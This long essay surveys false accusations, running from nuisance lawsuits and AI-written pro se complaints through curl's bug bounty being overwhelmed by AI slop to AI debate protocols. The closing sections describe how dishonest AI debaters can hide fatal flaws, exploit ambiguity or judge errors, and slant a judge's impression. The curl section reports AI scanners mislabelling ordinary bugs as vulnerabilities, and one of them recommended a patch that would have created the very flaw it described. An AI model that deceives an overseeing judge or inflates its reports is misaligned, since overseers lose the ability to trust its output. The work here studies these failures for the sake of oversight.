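*A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (Bebchuk, 1996) argues that a threat to go to trial can also become credible because the plaintiff doesn't pay for the whole case at once. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 on average, and litigating it costs each side $14,000, half before the trial and half during it. Taking the case through trial would lose the plaintiff $4,000 on average. But once the first $7,000 is spent, the plaintiff will go to trial, because spending another $7,000 brings in $10,000 on average. The defendant then faces $17,000 in further costs and damages, and might agree to settle for about $10,000. The prospect of that settlement makes the first $7,000 worth spending too, so the threat is credible from the start. A companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk, 1996), shows that dividing the costs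 more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

In *Advantage Defendant*, Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) reply that Bebchuk's result depends heavily on how he sets up the bargaining. They argue that if the two sides take turns making offers, the plaintiff gets nothing from the strategy Bebchuk describes. The plaintiff's advantage also shrinks when the defendant knows more than the plaintiff about who was at fault. In a model by Klement, such a defendant can show confidence by refusing to settle, so the plaintiff always has to bear some of the costs.

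The argument that costs are paid in stages works poorly for invented claims. The expected judgment has to be larger than the cost of the last stage, and in Rosenberg and Shavell's example the expected judgment is only $10. The argument better explains suits that have some merit but are expensive to try.

*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) notes that a plaintiff may also continue in the hope that new information will turn up during the case and make a trial worthwhile. A plaintiff who has sold the defendant's shares short may profit from a trial that lowers their price, even if the judgment would not cover the legal costs.

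### Suing before checking

Many plaintiffs don't know whether their claims are sound. In Bone's example, Paul has dizzy spells after an operation and wonders whether the surgeon made a mistake. The surgeon knows, but Paul wouldn't believe a denial. The surgeon made a mistake in half of such cases. Paul could consult a specialist first, or he could file a suit for $1,000 and see whether the surgeon offers to settle.

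If Paul files without checking, he has an even chance of wasting $1,000, an average loss of $500. He will consult the specialist if the specialist charges less than that. If the specialist charges more, filing may be the cheaper way to find out whether the surgeon made a mistake. But the surgeon's response isn't fully reliable, because a surgeon who made a mistake may also refuse to pay, hoping that Paul will infer innocence and give up. Bone shows that some plaintiffs will file without checking even when they know that baseless suits never win and never receive an offer.

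Cheaper filing makes this problem worse. If Paul could file for $100, checking first would be sure to pay only if it cost less than $50.

### Making the loser pay

In Britain the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. Rosenberg and Shavell show that this rule eliminates nuisance suits in their model. The defendant can spend $200 on a defense and get it back when the plaintiff withdraws, so the defendant has no reason to settle.

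The rule also helps plaintiffs with strong but small claims. The plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 would now be willing to go to trial, because the defendant would probably have to pay both sides' costs, so the defendant would settle for the full $300.

Plaintiffs with uncertain claims do worse when the loser pays both sides' costs. Suppose a plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning $1,000, and a trial still costs the plaintiff $250 and the defendant $200. Under the American rule, the plaintiff spends $250 to win $300 on average, so the threat of a trial is credible. If the loser pays, the plaintiff has a 70% chance of owing $450. That averages $315, more than the $300 average gain, so the plaintiff doesn't sue. Yet the claim may be true, and uncertain only because it rests on a new legal argument or on evidence that the defendant holds. The model also assumes that people care only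 about average gains and losses. A poor plaintiff who would be ruined by a bill for the other side's lawyers may give up an even stronger claim. Rosenberg and Shavell warn against treating their result as a recommendation.

From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the loser of a medical malpractice case pay the winner's legal fees. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared claims under this rule with claims under the usual American rule, where each side pays its own fees. Plaintiffs dropped more claims under the Florida rule. Those who continued won more often at trial and received larger settlements, as would be expected if the dropped claims were weak. But the same pattern could appear if plaintiffs also dropped true claims that were hard to prove, so the outcomes of the remaining cases can't show how many of the dropped claims were true.

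Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement, so that courts would not enforce any agreement to pay. A plaintiff who never intended to go to trial would then have no reason to file. Sichelman objects in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* that the option would also block legitimate suits. It could block the small claim with a 70% chance of success, which is too expensive to try under the American rule, so the plaintiff can only get money by settling.

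### Sanctions and stricter rules for filing

A 1983 revision of Rule 11 of the American federal courts required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing and required judges to penalize those who had not. Judges had been reluctant to impose penalties, partly because, as Rosenberg and Shavell note, a plaintiff can almost always find some arguable basis for a suit. A 1993 revision softened the rule by letting judges decide whether to impose a penalty and giving lawyers 21 days to withdraw a filing after the other side challenged it. The withdrawal period protects people who made an honest mistake, but it also protects a plaintiff who always planned to withdraw if the defendant fought back.

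Bone cites a study in which more than half of the disputes under the 1983 rule concerned an allegedly unjustified complaint. In a survey of lawyers, frivolous suits or claims were the most common reason for sanctions. Neither finding shows whether baseless suits became less common. Critics objected that judges disproportionately sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs. These plaintiffs often rely on new legal arguments or have to prove what an official was thinking, so their claims can look weak at the start even when they are true.

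Congress went further with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, passed in December 1995 over the president's veto. Bone says Congress acted mainly because it believed lawyers were filing baseless shareholder suits, some after little investigation in the rush to be first. The act requires plaintiffs to include specific facts that point to fraud in their complaint. It also normally postpones discovery, the costly exchange of documents and testimony, until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. A company can therefore defeat a baseless accusation before paying for discovery. But shareholders with a true accusation may need the company's documents to prove it.

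The law professor Stephen Choi compared shareholder suits from before and after the act, treating those that ended in dismissal or a very small settlement as nuisance suits. After the act, lawyers were less likely to sue without hard evidence, such as corrected accounts or a regulator's investigation. This was true even for the kind of suit that had previously earned more than a nuisance payment, which suggests that the act stopped some sound suits too. Sorting suits by outcome can misclassify individual cases, since a sound claim may settle for little and a company may pay a lot to end a frightening but baseless one.

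### How common are baseless suits?

The case for all these reforms depends on baseless suits being a serious problem, but there is little evidence that they are. Bone complains that lawmakers have relied on anecdotes and conjecture. He cites a Gallup survey from the early 1980s in which 31% of respondents thought lawsuits were justified less than half the time. This shows that lawsuits had a bad reputation, but most respondents had no way of knowing how many were baseless.

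The way many plaintiffs' lawyers are paid is also a reason to expect few baseless lawsuits. They work for a share of the winnings and earn nothing if the case fails, so they have a motive to turn away clients with hopeless cases. In one sample that Bone cites, 71% of plaintiffs had hired their lawyers on such terms. These lawyers may still take some baseless cases, because a third of a quick $6,000 settlement can be good pay for a few hours' work. But this arrangement leads them to avoid claims that a defendant is likely to fight.

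### Lawsuits written with AI

People who sue without a lawyer don't pass through this filter, and their number has grown quickly. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for almost two decades, but had reached 16.8% by 2025. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, who filed about 39,200 such suits that year, up from an average of 19,700 a year between 2015 and 2022.

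AI is a likely cause, though other changes may have contributed. Shah and Levy found the largest increases in simpler types of case, such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a good complaint is a large part of the work. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points more after they adjusted for earlier trends. They work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI, but their court figures don't depend on those tests.

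Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and probably has too few from self-represented plaintiffs, so it doesn't show how many of them use AI.

AI-assisted complaints often look better than they are. Colbert (2026), who worked at a defense firm in Minneapolis, describes in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* a growing number of filings that looked professional but were legally unsound. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar pattern in civil rights and other statutory cases. It flagged complaints based on features common in AI-written text, such as even sentence lengths and certain overused words. The median flagged complaint had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words,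 compared with 4.4 for the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Few cases reached a judgment, and among those there was no sign that AI improved the chance of winning.

A dismissal doesn't prove that an accusation was false. The plaintiff may have chosen the wrong court or missed a deadline. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others, and beginners make more procedural mistakes. Cohen-Sasson's measure can't establish who used AI, and his outcome figures leave out pending cases.

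Overall outcomes have changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within six months, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools arrived and 63% after. Cohen-Sasson's larger gap is compatible with this, because the flagged complaints made up only about a sixth of his finished cases, and their extra dismissals would raise the overall rate by little more than a percentage point. If most of the new suits were much weaker than the old ones, the overall rate should have risen more.

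The number of self-represented cases that settled within six months rose from about 390 per quarter before AI to more than 900 by mid-2025. Settlements rose only from about 20% to 23% of outcomes, so most of the increase came from the larger number of suits. Some defendants presumably paid because the claim was sound and others because paying was cheaper than fighting, but the court records don't separate the two.

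The suits also involve more work than before. In the second quarter of 2025, the average self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of cases also grew, so the total number of these entries per court rose by 158%. Shah and Levy worry particularly about government agencies, whose opponents can now file more cheaply while the agencies' cost of responding has not fallen. This gap between filing and defense costs makes nuisance suits profitable. Loser-pays rules may not help much, since a plaintiff with no money can't reimburse the defendant.

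Cheap drafting can help people with sound claims. One plaintiff, a Google software manager who speaks English as a second language, called AI a "game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He has had some early success in his suits. The new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest, however. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fees the court waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

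Courts have so far responded mostly with rules about the use of AI. According to Shah and Levy, most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, and interim guidance from 2024 bars federal judges from drafting opinions with it. Judges must still generously read complaints from people without lawyers and overlook technical defects. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the restriction on judges, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or through a special screening procedure. Bone, writing long before these tools existed, also thought early screening by judges was more promising than penalties or stricter filing rules. But screening takes judges' time, and Congress has added few district judgeships since 1990.

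## What happened to bug bounties when false reports became cheap to write?

Software projects face the same problem as the courts, often with nobody paid to do the screening. Bug bounties bring in reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Someone has to triage these reports by trying to reproduce each problem, deciding whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither, and checking whether somebody else has already reported it. In a small open-source project, the code's maintainers do this themselves, so they are both respondent and judge.

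With a language model, a plausible report takes minutes to write. One false report to the curl project was titled "Buffer overflow in strcpy". Strcpy is a standard function that copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided, so any use of it looks suspicious, but it is safe if the surrounding code has already checked the length. The accuser only has to point at the function, while a maintainer has to trace every route by which an attacker's text could reach it before rejecting the report.

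### How false reports ended curl's bounty

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has described the fate of its bounty in a long series of blog posts and weekly emails. The bounty started in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes. When Stenberg announced its end in January 2026, it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 for each. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%.

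In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning obviously machine-written nonsense. Others seemed just as bad, but he couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written them. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. If 15% of reports are real, the team rejects between five and six for every vulnerability it finds. If 5% are real, it rejects 19, which would take between 29 and 228 hours. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

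A false report might take only ten minutes to write with a chatbot, so even a very small chance of a reward could make it worthwhile.

curl tried several deterrents before it stopped paying. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but this relied on the honesty of the people it was meant to catch. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as invalid. That may worry someone with a record to protect, but newcomers can open another account the following week, much as the authors in Mitts's study could take a new pen name. Bans fail for the same reason. Stenberg also published a list of bad reports, but shame deters only people who know that their reports are bad. He thought many of the reporters sincerely believed they were helping and had been misled by the marketing of AI tools. Most of the false accusations may therefore have been unchecked rather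 than invented.

Some people suggested charging a fee for each report and refunding it if the report was valid. Stenberg agreed that a fee would probably reduce the number of reports considerably, but he found it too hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money, and he didn't want the work of managing it.

By the end of 2025, reports were arriving much faster. In his weekly email of December 20, Stenberg counted twelve on HackerOne in a week, none of them confirmed. A week later he counted nine more, one of them real. Some had taken a long time to disprove, and one was 736 lines long.

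AI tools were already finding real problems in curl when skilled people used them. In October 2025 the curl team finished working through 809 possible issues that two such tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had flagged. About 15% were real problems, according to Stenberg's October 17 email, which led to roughly 120 fixes. Those fixes included ordinary bugs, so the 15% isn't directly comparable with the share of bounty reports that were vulnerabilities. But it shows that AI use alone can't explain why the bounty reports were so poor.

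The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on January 31, 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that a bounty creates "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

### Did ending the payments stop the false reports?

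When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-sharing site GitHub. The number of reports fell, though Stenberg wrote in an email on February 12, 2026 that some slop had already reached the new inbox. Later that month, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that reports had largely stopped coming in and wondered whether people hadn't found the new address yet. GitHub was badly suited to the job because, among other problems, the team couldn't publish invalid reports there or label them as slop. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments.

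The slop reports did not come back. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities.

| Period | Payments | Platform | Number of reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About two a week in the first half, more by December | Below 5% |
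| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Ending the payments may not explain the drop in false reports, because AI models were improving quickly over the same months. The move to GitHub also makes the February drop hard to interpret. The return to HackerOne is more informative. If people had sent false reports mainly because of the platform, they should have come back in March. They didn't, so either the missing money or the better models must explain most of the change.

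The rise in good reports almost certainly came from the models, since ending a payment gives nobody a reason to report more. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same trend, people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. By his own account, the poll was informal and mainly reached his friends, but it is unlikely that all of these projects had just ended a bounty.

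Better models could also explain why the false reports disappeared. In the earlier example, inventing a flaw was more profitable than finding a real one because the search cost 400. If a better model cuts that cost to 20, the profit from an honest report rises to 880, compared with 590 from an invented one. People who never meant to deceive anyone would also send fewer false reports, since their tools now find real bugs.

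Payments alone were clearly not enough to cause a flood of false reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects with bounties, had no comparable surge. Something else about curl must have mattered, perhaps its fame. But Ruby was among the projects that noticed the rise in good reports in 2026, which again suggests that the models caused it.

The bounty probably attracted some of the false reports, and ending it may have helped curl get rid of them sooner, but the curl record can't show how large this effect was. A better test would follow projects that kept paying bounties through 2026, to see whether their false reports disappeared too. There may now be fewer such projects. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped accepting reports on March 27, according to *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a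 blog post by the company Pinggy.

In 2025 Stenberg worried that ending payments would drive away skilled researchers. There is little sign of that so far, though paid researchers might have found flaws that others missed. According to Stenberg, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Aisle's engineers alone had found 35 over the previous year or so.

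### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

A report can describe a real problem but wrongly call it a vulnerability. This became the most common error once the models improved, and it makes the share of confirmed reports hard to interpret.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Selected companies and open-source projects got access through Project Glasswing. Someone with access used Mythos to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the curl team a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed with only one, a low-severity flaw, as Stenberg describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. According to the report, the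 AI system had checked each finding against the source code, but that check evidently didn't settle whether the behaviour was a security problem.

The same report listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost all of them were real. Its accuracy therefore depended heavily on whether the team was checking its claims about vulnerabilities or about other bugs.

Anthropic had started a service called OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports to projects that sign up, without a person reviewing them first (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). curl joined at the end of October. On November 5 it received a larger batch, in an email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

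| The team's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 reports, 40 were false as accusations of a security flaw, but 41 pointed to something worth fixing. The one that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its recommended patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A judge who accepts a false accusation can therefore create a real flaw by acting on it.

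Anthropic's own figure is much higher. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the company's findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. The security firm VulnCheck questions how this figure accounts for duplicates and withdrawn findings. Part of the gap may also come from how "valid" is defined. In curl's batch, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, close to Anthropic's figure, but only 11% identified a vulnerability.

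Reporters often exaggerate how serious a flaw is, and Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for them to understate it. This would make sense if people get more credit for a vulnerability than for a bug. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue that researchers and companies can point to as evidence of their skill.

The confirmed share also depends on how strict the judge is. By November curl was deliberately rejecting more of the least serious reports, because many described combinations of settings that no real application would use. This lowers the share even if the reports stay the same. A low share also doesn't necessarily mean poor work. Stenberg's email of June 12, 2026 describes a week in which an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits studied curl's code in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer found 22 issues, and the team was treating one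 as a confirmed vulnerability. That is 4.5%, about the same as the share among bounty reports in 2025, although this work was clearly not slop.

Because the maintainers judge reports about their own work, they could also be too quick to dismiss one, especially when they are tired. A reporter who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to the organisation behind the CVE catalogue, as one did in February. Stenberg says this is one reason curl can't ignore all minor vulnerabilities, since someone else would then assign them CVE numbers.

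### When true reports arrive faster than fixes

Better reports gave the maintainers more work. They can close a false report once they have disproved it, but a true one also needs a patch, a search for when the flaw entered the code, and a public advisory explaining who is affected. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (May 2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his time on them, on top of working weeks already about 50 hours long. For the first time, his wife had told him she was worried about his hours. The June release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, according to his email of June 26, 2026.

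*curl summer of bliss* (2026) then announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, except from customers with paid support contracts. By July, the team was mostly worn out by reports that were worth reading. Pinggy's post attributes the pause to AI slop, but the figure it cites, a confirmed share below 5%, comes from 2025.

The maintainers came back rested, having had time for new features and other neglected work. Stenberg (2026) reported afterwards that no emergency had forced them to interrupt the break. No company had bought a support contract to keep its access either, and he concluded that commercial users weren't worried. At the rate he had described in May, more than 30 reports would have arrived in July, and he expected many of them to arrive at once when the form reopened. But only seven arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability,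 according to his email of August 8, 2026. Some people may have lost interest or reported flaws to other projects instead. It isn't clear how many real flaws stayed unreported as a result.

In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, which made the risk of such a pause easier to see. Under the right conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward. If the researcher had sent the report on July 1, the maintainers would not have read it for a month. Stenberg considers a successful attack very difficult, but the team had to read the report to learn that.

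Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read these reports before a fix is available. Stenberg accepts this risk for less serious flaws because the maintainers can no longer keep up alone. He expects the change to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work per report.

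Other projects have the same problem on a larger scale. By May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of this ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. As of early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. Garrity's own account, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that since September Anthropic's total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000 and the number marked as fixed by 15.

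Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no outside reviewer has examined, so the total makes the backlog look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The ledger also includes 1,654 duplicates, which can take up maintainers' time without giving them anything new to fix.

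By the end of November, confirmed fixes had risen to 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Such a large jump in a few weeks suggests that the earlier count had missed some finished work. Maintainers may soon have to work faster, because Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for the more serious flaws.

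## When does a right of reply expose a false objection?

At curl, the maintainers did most of the work of disproving a false report. In a debate, by contrast, the respondent answers the accusation, the accuser has to defend it, and the judge rules on whatever they still dispute. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this exposes a false accusation, and much depends on whether the accuser has to say where the flaw is.

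### What opposed advocates can reveal

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts study a judge who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold evidence but can't forge it, because the judge can verify whatever they show. A wary judge may learn the truth from just one of them. If a seller proves only that a machine lasts at least five years, a wary buyer assumes it lasts exactly five, so a seller whose machine lasts eight has a reason to prove eight. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller wants and what the seller could have shown.

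A less sophisticated judge needs parties with opposing interests. Competition alone isn't enough, since two sellers may both want to hide the same defect. But if some informed party would gain from a correction whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, that party supplies the missing evidence, and even a naive judge decides correctly. For example, if an accuser shows that a company's sales fell in March, the company can show that they rose over the year.

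In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who should look for evidence. In their model, a decision-maker can keep things as they are or move in one of two directions, and there may be evidence for either. The decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searches, so pay depends only on the decision. Evidence for both directions cancels out and nothing changes, so a neutral investigator who finds both earns no more than one who finds nothing.

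Suppose a search costs 12 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus if the decision moves. Searching in one direction earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching in both directions earns it 48% of the time, because the decision moves only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 150 to make it worthwhile, and the decision-maker pays 72 on average for work that costs 24. Two advocates are cheaper if each earns a bonus only when the decision goes their way. Each wins 24% of the time by searching and never otherwise, so a bonus of 50 is enough, and the average total payment is 24. If a search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to search twice.

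Pay in this model depends only on the decision, but *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisan agents are also cheaper than impartial ones when pay can depend on the information they provide.

These results help explain why an institution might want a paid accuser, but they are less informative about invented flaws. Milgrom and Roberts assume that nobody can forge evidence, and the advocates in the example above search only for evidence that exists. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), both parties can distort the evidence at a cost, and the judge wants both an accurate decision and a cheap procedure. When both parties testify, each distorts less than it would alone. The judge hears both if testifying is cheap, one if it costs more, and neither if it is very expensive.

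A simple example shows why hearing a second party can help. Suppose exaggerating a claim by $e$ dollars costs $e^2/200$ dollars. A party whose word alone decides the award exaggerates by 100 dollars, because any further exaggeration costs more than it gains. If the judge instead averages reports from two opposed parties, each extra dollar of exaggeration moves the award by only 50 cents. Each party then exaggerates by 50 dollars, and the two exaggerations cancel. But if exaggeration costs almost nothing, as it does for a language model, both parties can exaggerate almost without limit. A debate between models therefore needs some other way to make false objections lose.

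### Making the critic name a step

AI debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One reason to expect this is that a false claim about a long piece of reasoning must conflict with the facts somewhere. If the liar has to keep answering narrower questions, it will eventually give an answer the judge can check. The same reasoning should protect a proposer, the model that gives an answer, from a critic that lies about that answer.

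Suppose a proposer adds the numbers 14, 23, 8, 31, 17, 5, 42 and 10 and correctly gets 150. The critic says the sum is wrong. The proposer writes out the running totals: 14, 37, 45, 76, 93, 98, 140 and 150. The judge then makes the critic say which half of the calculation contains the mistake.

1. The critic accepts the fourth total, 76, so the alleged mistake must be in the second half.
2. The critic rejects the sixth total, 98, so the mistake must lie between 76 and 98.
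3. The critic accepts the fifth total, 93, so the mistake must be in the step from 93 to 98.

The number added there is 5, so the judge checks that 93 + 5 = 98, and the critic loses. If the critic had answered differently, the questions would have led to a different addition, which would also have been correct. At every stage the critic has accepted an earlier total and rejected a later one, so when only one addition separates them, the critic must be claiming that this addition is wrong. Twenty such questions are enough for a sum of a million numbers.

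A true accusation succeeds in the same way. If the proposer had written 141 instead of 140 and finished with 151, an honest critic could win by accepting 98 and rejecting 141.

The critic can also name the faulty step directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read when the proposer writes out every step of a calculation and the critic points to one. For a calculation with $m$ elementary steps, the judge reads at most about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, which is 23 bits for a million steps. Nearly all of those bits encode the location the critic chose. The result assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never makes a mistake when checking a single step.

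A right of reply doesn't expose the objection "this argument is not rigorous enough." The objection doesn't identify a faulty step, so the judge can't narrow it down, and it doesn't set a standard for rigor, so the critic can always ask for more detail. The judge can make the objection testable by requiring the critic to name a step and explain how its conclusion could be false even if the earlier steps are true.

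*Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people about physics problems, describes several rules against such evasions. Debaters had to state separate claims and objections, and the debate continued on one of them. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement can prevent this. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

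### When nobody can find the flaw

The sum was an easy case because an honest critic could find any mistake by adding up the numbers. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Computers can quickly establish that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what those are. A dishonest proposer claims that it has no such factors, then splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. An honest critic knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't reliably say which without finding the factors. The proposer can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and the critic still won't know which ones contain a factor.

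The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false conclusion F, the proposer picks a statement A that neither side can settle and makes two claims: A is true, and A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The proposer can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them is false, and neither side can tell which.

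An honest critic can then say only "there is a flaw somewhere that I cannot locate," and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the unsound one. If the unsound argument has one bad step in 10,000, checking 100 steps at random finds it 1% of the time.

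If the judge counts objections that don't identify a specific flaw, a critic can defeat any long, sound argument without finding anything wrong with it. But if the judge ignores these objections, an unsound argument survives as long as its flaw is well hidden.

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest side may be able to defend itself by explaining that factoring is notoriously hard and checking the standard test is not. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build misleading arguments that looked much like honest ones. An expert may sense that something is wrong, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

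Small doubts also add up in honest arguments. One of Barnes and Christiano's arguments already had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. If the chance of error per step is 4%, that falls to 29%. The judge would have to tell 99% confidence from 96% on individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano consider unrealistic.

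### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) choose the second rule, under which a flaw counts only if the critic can locate it. To make flaws easier to locate, they require the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic either accepts the argument or names one step, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, while the judge does far less.

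If human judgement is consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A false accusation fails because the disputed step is correct. An honest critic wins by checking the argument's steps until they find a flawed one. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

People often disagree about a step, however, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a proposer reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic objects, the judge asks a group of raters. The proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

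Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument, so the theorem needs a stability condition: if no estimate is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of $K$ but not with the length of the argument. Even when $K$ is 1, the published protocol has the judge measure opinion to within about a sixth of a percentage point, which takes many millions of ratings. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

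The margin for error also lets debaters slant their statements without being penalized by the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can shade its estimates slightly in every round and still win. The information it conveys this way about some other matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A judge can therefore reach the correct verdict and still get a slanted impression of other things the debaters mentioned.

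The main limitation is that everything must be written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer by a short route, while the version a person could check is too long to produce. The theorems also don't cover a judge who gets some questions wrong, and a critic trained to win would have a strong incentive to look for those questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works if a limited number of human judgements, or a random selection of them, are mistaken.

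### Letting the critic express doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which a critic can doubt an argument without locating the flaw. The proposer (the paper's "prover") divides its claim into subclaims, and the critic (the "estimator") gives a probability that each is true. The proposer then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until the judge can settle what remains.

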